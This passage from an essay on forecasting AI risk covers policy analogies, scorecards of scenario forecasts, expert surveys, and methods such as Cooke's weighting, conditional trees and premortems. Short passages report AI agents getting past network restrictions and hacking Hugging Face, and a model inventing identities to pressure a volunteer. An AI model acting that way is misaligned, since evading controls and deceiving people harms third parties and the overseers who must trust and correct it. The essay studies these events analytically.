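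In Khong's account, officials use an analogy to define the problem, judge what is at stake and find a response. They also use it to compare their options, because they infer from the earlier case which ones would work, which would be morally acceptable and which would be dangerous. Three analogies mattered most:

- Korea, 1950: Communist forces invaded their southern neighbor, and American troops drove them back. Seen this way, Vietnam was another invasion that American troops could defeat.
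- Munich, 1938: Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war followed. Seen this way, a retreat from Vietnam would lead to a bigger war later.
- Dien Bien Phu, 1954: Vietnamese forces defeated a French army and ended French rule. Seen this way, the Americans would lose too and should get out.

Khong thinks the Korean analogy best explains the details of Johnson's decision to intervene in Vietnam. China had entered the Korean War after American troops advanced toward its border. Johnson sent troops to Vietnam but rejected the heaviest bombing of the North, which might have brought China into this war too. Fear of communism could explain why he intervened, but not why he limited the bombing.

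George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that the United States would repeat the French defeat in Vietnam. He also listed how Vietnam differed from Korea, where the Americans had a United Nations mandate and a stable government to defend, and faced an enemy army that had openly crossed a border. The list was probably more useful than his analogy because his colleagues could check each difference, but it did not persuade them. Khong explains such failures with the psychology of schemas. Policymakers tend to pick a past crisis that comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface, then interpret new facts to fit it, just as entrenched technical experts do with a familiar fault.

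Analogies can shift people's policy preferences without fully determining them. In a 2011 experiment, most people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing and punishment. A smaller majority of those who read about it as a "virus" also preferred the tougher approach, but this group gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.

### Nuclear weapons, aircraft and microbes

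That experiment appears in Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI), which collects 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a blurry picture of the web. Three comparisons with older technologies lead to different policies.

| Analogy | What it highlights | What it hides | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mass death, races between states, spread to more countries | Private companies build AI, most uses are peaceful, and models are easy to copy | Treaties, inspections, export controls |
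| Aviation | Accidents, and how an industry can learn from them | Engineers understand aircraft far better than AI models, and people survive to investigate a crash | Certification before use, incident reports, independent investigators |
| Biotechnology | Accidents and misuse in research, and the danger of things that multiply | Microbes do not plan ways around containment | Stricter containment for more dangerous work |

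Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium stocks and look for large enrichment plants, but a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy onto a few disks. The advanced chips used for training are closer to uranium, because few companies can make them and large data centers are hard to hide. The nuclear analogy therefore applies better to building the most powerful models than to using them. Making Science Public (2024) quotes a critic who argues that nuclear-style rules would protect technology companies from competition without stopping people from building powerful AI.

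Flying became safe partly because investigators studied many crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. The same approach could work for frequent, limited AI failures, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. Aviation also shows how precedent can mislead regulators. American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a modified version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s, without fully understanding the danger of its new flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An official who approves an AI model because it resembles the previous one could make a similar mistake.

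In 1974, before gene splicing had caused any known disaster, leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, they agreed to require stricter containment for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. Regulators later relaxed many of the rules because the experiments seemed safer than people had feared. Supporters of a pause in AI development can cite the biologists' early caution, and opponents of strict rules can cite the later relaxation. Anthropic loosely modeled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. But AI agents, unlike microbes, can look for gaps in the rules meant to contain them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents found ways past network restrictions.

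Newer research looks at comparisons people may not notice they are making. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) points to work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight ways of describing AI as if it were human. Such descriptions could affect policy, because an official who hears that a model "lied" may think about blame and punishment, while one who hears that it "malfunctioned" may think about product safety. Maas warns that treating AI as a product can lead regulators to neglect risks that arise during development, before there is a product to sell.

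Some computer scientists prefer to avoid such comparisons. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) calls modern AI fundamentally new and objects to articles describing it as "just like X". That is a good reason to distrust conclusions that rest only on a comparison. But officials still have to decide whether to put diplomats, a safety regulator or the researchers themselves in charge, and each of the three analogies suggests a different answer.

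### What policy professionals know

Precedents may be a good guide to how governments will respond to AI, even if they are a poor guide to how AI will behave. Maas explains that lawyers and courts often stretch existing law to cover a new technology because this is easier than writing new law and avoids reopening old disputes. Changing a treaty can take many years. Someone who knows export controls, emergency powers and product liability can therefore list what a government could do next month. An engineer may have a better idea of what the government should do but not know that it would require a new law, or which agency would have to enforce it.

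Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that policy knowledge is becoming more important. The people with the best AI forecasting records earned them mostly by extrapolating technical trends and reasoning about how models might go wrong. What happens next depends more on politics, such as whether the United States and China negotiate and how the public reacts to a serious incident. According to Nardo, the technical forecasts in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" held up, while most of the political and cultural ones failed, and *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern.

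The record is more mixed than that. The first six predictions in the table come from the 2021 essay, and the other three come from *AI 2027*.

| Prediction | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots lead to models that write notes to themselves, then to teams of agents | Technical | Correct |
| Developers train agents partly on games such as Diplomacy | Technical | Wrong: they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research |
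| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Industrial | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | Political | Correct, but it happened in 2022 |
| AI propaganda surges | Political | Much less than predicted |
| Ideological groups split into separate internets by 2026 | Cultural | Wrong |
| China centralizes its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026 | Political | Wrong: its companies still compete |
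| The Pentagon expands direct contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026 | Political | Broadly correct: Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 |
| The US government threatens AI companies with the Defense Production Act, an emergency law | Political | Correct |

Kokotajlo accepts most of the misses on the list. Interviewed about the essay in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had "basically missed" on propaganda. But he was unsure how far off he had been, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Political forecasts can be harder both to make and to grade than forecasts of benchmark scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of that scenario, also counts the propaganda forecast as a miss and gives the same dates for the chip controls.

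In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), an outside evaluator graded 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly figures add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The evaluator had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, but did not count them separately, and graded mostly by intuition in about an hour.

The evidence on *AI 2027* fits Nardo's argument less well. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading covers only 2025 and includes little about politics. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track by April 2026. It found that most predictions about capabilities were running late while those about safety, security and governance were doing better, which is nearly the opposite of Nardo's pattern. But its table lists only four predictions as behind,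 which doesn't clearly support such a broad conclusion about capabilities.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also finds that the scenario came close on relations between Washington and the AI companies, though FutureSearch has a stake in the result because it helped forecast the scenario's timelines. In February 2026 the US defense secretary labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch compares this with a passage in which people sympathetic to AI safety lose their influence or their jobs in 2027. The comparison is loose, since the scenario was about individuals and the government acted against a company. FutureSearch also notes that China, which plays a major part in the scenario, had done little that was publicly known by April 2026.

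A third scenario, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", shows why technical and political forecasts are hard to separate. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. That prediction was about technology and business, but it also affects the essay's argument about geopolitics, because a country has less control over a lead in AI if capable models are free to download.

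Nardo is right that the scenarios were wrong about China and propaganda. But policy professionals might not have done better, since the political experts Tetlock studied barely beat random guessing. A fair test would need predictions that policy professionals made in 2021 about the same events.

### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. It emailed its members and those of an international network of similar institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026, and published the results in July. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section.

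Among respondents who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were at least 65 years old. Only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research. By their own rating, 73% were familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, and 39% with technical developments in AI. The results therefore reflect the expectations of a well-connected and mostly American group, and Brandt and Segal do not present them as representative of the wider population.

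More than 80% of respondents expected governments' rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent. They were split on how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI, with 46% expecting only a few and 54% expecting the ability to spread to dozens. Only 10% answered near the middle of the 0-to-100 scale on that question, so an average would describe few respondents' views.

The respondents agreed about institutions, which most of them know well. Only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI, and nearly 70% expected leading AI companies to gain more leverage from it than any other nonstate group. They disagreed about who will be able to build AI, which depends partly on whether progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power. More diplomatic experience would not help much with that technical question. Their agreement about institutions could still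 be a shared mistake, since many of them have similar careers and read the same journals.

Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected a few actors to stay in control, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and older. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the survey can't show whether it comes from differences in technical knowledge, careers or memories of earlier technologies.

One answer seems to show Khong's mechanism. When asked how a binding international treaty would affect who can build advanced AI, 43% of respondents said it would concentrate that ability in fewer hands. A treaty could instead spread it, for example by giving poorer countries access to shared computers. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents imagined a Cold War arms control agreement, meant to limit how many countries have a weapon. Respondents had to supply the details themselves because the question mentioned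 only a "binding international AI treaty or governance framework".

CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* also asked how likely a treaty with real enforcement was by 2035, and described the enforcement as "analogous to the IAEA safeguards system", which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. This question came in a later section than the one about the treaty's effects, so it probably did not cause the 43%. But its wording suggests that the people who wrote the survey also found the nuclear precedent natural.

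More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would push governments toward more coherent rules. CFR went further in its summary, writing that they considered an accident "the most likely trigger for change". But respondents had been asked how much each event would change their estimates if it happened, not which event was most likely to bring about change.

### A restriction that did not count

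LEAP's ninth survey asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Some participants expected an early restriction because the EU's AI Act would give regulators new powers in August 2026, and because Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model. Those who expected a later restriction argued that voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

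The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because the question required a government to restrict a model's initial release, and Anthropic had already released both. The institute was right to apply its rule strictly, since changing the question afterward would make the forecasters' scores unfair.

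The question's wording matched a familiar kind of regulation, in which a company needs permission before it can sell a new drug or aircraft. The government instead used a tool designed for weapons and other sensitive goods, which it could apply to a model already on the market. The participants who expected regulators to act after release had understood something important about governments, but they could not score a point for it on this question.

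Suppose a government has four legal ways to restrict a powerful model, and each has an independent 15% chance of use before a certain date. The chance that it uses at least one is:

1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%

A forecaster asked about only one of these restrictions should answer 15%, even though she thinks the chance of some restriction is nearly 50%. A reader who takes her 15% as the chance of any government action will badly underestimate that chance. Nobody asked LEAP's participants the broader question, so we don't know whether they would have foreseen the June directive. An official who had worked on export controls might have suggested adding them to the question, but only if she already thought of an AI model as something a country could export.

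## Methods for correcting expert judgment

Researchers have developed several methods to make better use of experts' knowledge and limit the damage from their mistaken beliefs. Most come from fields with more data than AI risk has, and it is often unclear how well they work for an event that has never happened.

### Testing experts before using their numbers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out his "classical model" in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. In this model, experts take a test, and the results determine how much each person's forecast counts.

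1. An analyst writes about 20 questions from the experts' field. She knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
3. The analyst scores each expert for calibration and for informativeness, and multiplies the two scores.
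4. She averages the experts' answers to the real question, using these products as weights. Anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff gets no weight.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values to fall in them. The calibration score measures how far the actual counts are from this:

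D = Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2·N·D)

- N is the number of questions.
- sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i.
- pᵢ is the expected share: 5%, 45%, 45% or 5%.
- χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which describes how much such counts vary by chance.

The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

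| True values in the four intervals | 2·N·D | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The last expert gave 90% ranges that missed half of the true values. Narrower ranges score higher on informativeness, so experts can't get the highest weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. But narrow ranges don't make up for overconfidence. If the four experts had informativeness scores of 0.5, 1, 1 and 3, their weights would be 0.5, 0.62, 0.10 and 0.0004.

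Most experts do badly on such tests. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which about seven in ten of the 320 experts scored below 0.05 on calibration. Weighting experts by performance beat a plain average in 32 of the 33 studies, but only when the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, objected in 2008 that this comparison was unfair. He left out one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and then scored the forecasts on the omitted questions. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Cooke replied that this check was biased against his method, because omitting a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight just before that question is scored. In their 2017 review, Colson and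 Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weighting then won in 26 of 33 studies.

It won because its ranges were about twice as informative as those of the plain average, though its calibration was somewhat worse. A company planning its budget might accept that trade, while a government worried about surprises might prefer the plain average's wider ranges.

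The harder problem for AI catastrophe is finding suitable test questions. Cooke and his colleagues have used the model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, and glaciologists can take a test on recent changes in the same ice. AI experts could take a test on next year's benchmark scores or company revenues, but this would mostly reward knowledge of trends. In the XPT, accuracy on such questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk.

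The model might work better if applied separately to parts of the problem. Analysts could test engineers on how long new safeguards withstand attack and officials on how quickly governments respond to incidents, then use each group's answers only on its own subject. This would suit experts whose skill is real but narrow. Someone would still have to combine the answers into a probability of catastrophe, and no test covers that step.

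### Conditional trees

Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, it may help to find an earlier event that would change it. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which event with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 would raise this estimate most, and repeated the question for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The answers form a tree in which each branch leads to a new estimate.

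The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, most of them with precise rules for deciding the outcome. After a quick screening, eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 worried experts rated a smaller set. The ratings used a measure called the value of information, which is large only if an event is reasonably likely and would also change someone's mind:

VOI = P(C)·D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C)·D(P(U | not C), P(U))

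D(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

- U is extinction from AI by 2100.
- C is the earlier event.
- D measures how far a new estimate q is from the old estimate p.

McCaslin and colleagues divided the result by its highest possible value, which a person would get from learning for certain whether U will happen. The quotient is the share of the person's uncertainty about U that they expect to lose by learning the answer to the question.

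One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, or certain housing and jobs. Their extinction estimate would rise to 10% if that happened and fall to about 0.05% if it did not. For this forecaster, the formula gives the question 0.0020 out of a possible 0.0079, or 25%. The question was the superforecasters' top-rated one for 2030, with an average of 3.55%, but the average would have been about 0.5% without that one person.

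The superforecasters rated the new questions for 2030 as nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. That is encouraging, although the sites were not trying to find informative questions. However, the ratings of individual questions were unstable. The same superforecasters had given one-minute answers two months earlier, and the 2030 questions' informativeness based on those answers had a correlation of just 0.03 with the later ratings. Some participants also gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their overall estimate, and the survey software had to prompt them to try again.

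Questions about 2050 to 2070 would remove about 6% of the experts' uncertainty on average, compared with only 0.6% for questions about 2030. The most informative question was whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070, which is of little use to a government that has to decide this decade.

Some of the indicators have become easier to judge since 2023. The percentages below are the average chances that each group gave.

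| Indicator | Superforecasters | Experts | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a leading developer reports that its AI behaved deceptively, or an inquiry finds that it did | 32% | 66% | Apparently met |
| By 2050, developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power, for example by hacking | 38% | 54% | Arguable |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 37% | No known case |
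| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 17% | Open, but leading companies have grown faster than this |

Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a volunteer, which seems to satisfy the deception question. Superforecasters had expected such an event to multiply their estimates by 3.2 on average, while experts had expected a factor of only 1.1. A new survey could check whether the superforecasters did become more worried.

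The shutdown question is harder. Manifold's prediction market on it, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, and the company paused parts of its development, but that may not count as an attempt to disable the system.

A precisely worded question can also miss what the expert meant. One interviewee's indicator for 2026 was AI systems helping to develop AI systems, which has happened. The formal question instead requires two of three other developments: review articles written entirely by AI in well-ranked journals, commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey in which mechanical engineers say they can't do their research without AI. The question could resolve as "no" even though the interviewee was right.

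Few people have forecast these indicators. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was at 34% in December 2025. Metaculus' question with the same title was at 7.9% in January 2025, with 16 forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a simpler way to use such events. Governments would decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI carrying out more than half of AI research. They could do this without agreeing on a probability of extinction.

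### Checking whether forecasts contradict each other

Researchers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent without waiting for outcomes. For example, a forecaster who gives extinction by 2050 a higher chance than extinction by 2100 has made an error. Checking accuracy takes longer, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites earlier work in which more consistent AI forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Someone with inconsistent probabilities can be persuaded to accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies consistency tests to forecasts of stock returns several years ahead.

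The prices in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* show how the check works. In May 2026 they implied a 45% chance of near-extinction from AI if developers shut down a power-seeking system, and 13% if they did not. With Manifold's earlier 66% chance of such a shutdown, the overall risk is:

0.66 × 45% + 0.34 × 13% ≈ 34%

The same calculation gives about 17% when it uses the question about people losing access to money and elections. The prices come from different months, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on either figure.

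A consistent forecast can still be wrong, since someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance and someone who gives it 20% can both pass every test. Consistency checks are most useful for finding answers that people gave without thinking them through. For example, ESPAI respondents gave a higher median estimate for extinction from one cause than for extinction from any cause.

### Premortems

None of these methods will help with a failure that nobody has listed. In a premortem, which Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member spends a few minutes writing down why. The leader then collects one reason at a time from each member, and the team revises the plan. People who would hesitate to criticize a colleague's plan can offer reasons for the failure because everyone has the same task.

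Klein writes in his article that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 experiments he cites, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, support a weaker claim. People produced more reasons when they treated an outcome as certain, whether they imagined it in the past or the future, but the researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked about 180 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. Lower confidence is helpful if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not show that the participants had found the plan's real weaknesses.

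Before the UK AI Security Institute ran its hacking exercise in July 2026, staff could have imagined that it was August and the exercise had harmed a stranger. This might not have led anyone to mention the open internet access, which is easier to notice in hindsight, but it would at least have made them think about people outside the institute, whom their usual precautions did not protect.

A premortem can also make a failure seem more likely than it is, because people find an event more believable once they have explained it. Teams should therefore use premortems to add to the list of dangers and estimate the probabilities separately.

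### Outsiders and mixed teams

People from other fields may think of failures that specialists miss. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve internally and then posted online, where more than 12,000 scientists could attempt them. The further a problem was from a solver's field, the more likely the solver was to win. But the companies could test each solution, and the outsiders who entered presumably thought they had something to offer. A developer that invited warnings about AI from everyone could not test most of those warnings.

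Nikolaus Franke, Marion Poetz and Martin Schreier asked carpenters, roofers and inline skaters how to make safety gear that people would be more willing to wear. Participants' ideas for another group's gear were more original than their ideas for their own, but harder to put into use. In a study of patents on carbon nanotubes and related materials, Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili found that the patents that opened up new topics tended to come from narrow, deep searches within a field. Outsiders may be good at suggesting that something is wrong, but it often takes a specialist to identify the problem.

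This is an argument for mixed teams, but choosing a mix of people is not enough. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 studies of groups whose members each knew something the others did not. These groups spent most of their time discussing what everyone already knew, and were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all the information. An outsider on an AI company's release committee could know the decisive fact and never mention it. It should help to have members write down their views before they talk, and to give the outsider a specific task, such as explaining how the release could harm a hospital.

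Mixed teams have not settled disputes about AI risk, and they changed few minds in the XPT or the adversarial collaboration that followed. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute have since held a workshop where professional forecasters and subject experts looked for policies that would reduce the risk. The workshop gave the experts' ideas to people with practice in assigning probabilities. This is a sensible division of labor, but the organizers did not test whether the two groups forecast better together than either does alone.

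### Incident reporting

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system for flight crews to report such events. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that punishes them, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

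Flying became much safer in the following decades, but aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems improved too, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. Other industries have found it hard to get people to report. In 2012, US government inspectors found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients in Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Staff often did not think the events were the kind they had to report. A new kind of AI failure would be especially easy to leave out for the same reason.

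Voluntary reports also can't show whether a danger is growing. If 1,000 incidents happen each year and people go from reporting 10% of them to 30%, the number of reports triples even though the danger hasn't grown. AI developers can avoid part of this problem by searching their records, as Anthropic did when it found incidents that nobody had reported.

People often take a near miss as evidence of safety, so an incident report should state what prevented the harm. In the UK exercise, the maintainer refused the malicious code. If the report records only that no harm occurred, readers may credit the safeguards when a stranger's good judgment prevented it. Incident reports can help people learn about parts of a task that otherwise provides little feedback, such as how quickly staff detect a problem and which controls fail together. They would still provide little evidence about whether a far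 more capable system would behave the same way.

### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI models can now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI and human forecasts of economic data, conflicts, elections and similar subjects. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

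The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extended the comparison statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

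Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by August, including the superforecasters, none clearly beat that price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Parity between people and machines on those questions may partly mean that both stay close to the market. Forecasters have no market price to rely on when nobody is trading on an event.

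Other evidence also suggests that AI has caught up on ordinary questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* showed its professionals still ahead of the bots in a tournament that ended in April 2026. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI equaled or beat top human performance in the Metaculus Cup as well.

Most questions that matter for AI policy are conditional, such as whether a treaty would lower the risk. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

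Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. If governments sign treaties mainly when they are frightened, treaties will correlate with high risk even if each one lowers it. An AI forecaster could try to separate a policy's effect from the conditions that lead to it by considering every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for a human panel. The institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it causes. Success in the game may not carry over to the real world, where researchers can't rerun events.

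Like human experts, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before it did. Models learn from human writing, so they may have inherited people's assumption that progress would be slower. Asking many copies of the same model would not correct an error they all share.

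For now, AI forecasters are most useful for work that human experts rarely have time for, such as checking thousands of forecasts for contradictions or updating a conditional tree every day. Their record gives no more direct evidence about unprecedented catastrophes than the superforecasters' record does.

The table matches each distortion to the method that addresses it most directly.

| Distortion | Method | Strength of the evidence |
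|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Cooke's performance weights | Moderate where test questions resemble the target; none for AI catastrophe |
| Arguing over estimates that nobody can check | Conditional trees | Weak: one small study with unstable ratings |
| Probabilities that contradict one another | Consistency checks | Strong for finding contradictions, limited for improving accuracy |
| Entrenchment | Premortems | Weak: people give more reasons, but nobody has shown that they are the right ones |
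| Blind spots shared by a profession | Outsiders and mixed teams | Moderate for solving problems whose answers people can test; weak for forecasting AI risk |
| Deference in groups | Written views before discussion | Moderate: groups clearly neglect what only one member knows, but the remedy is untested on AI risk |
| Treating near misses as proof of safety | Incident reports that state what prevented the harm | Suggestive in aviation; little evidence yet for AI |
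| Underestimating AI progress | AI forecasters | Poor: they have made the same mistake |
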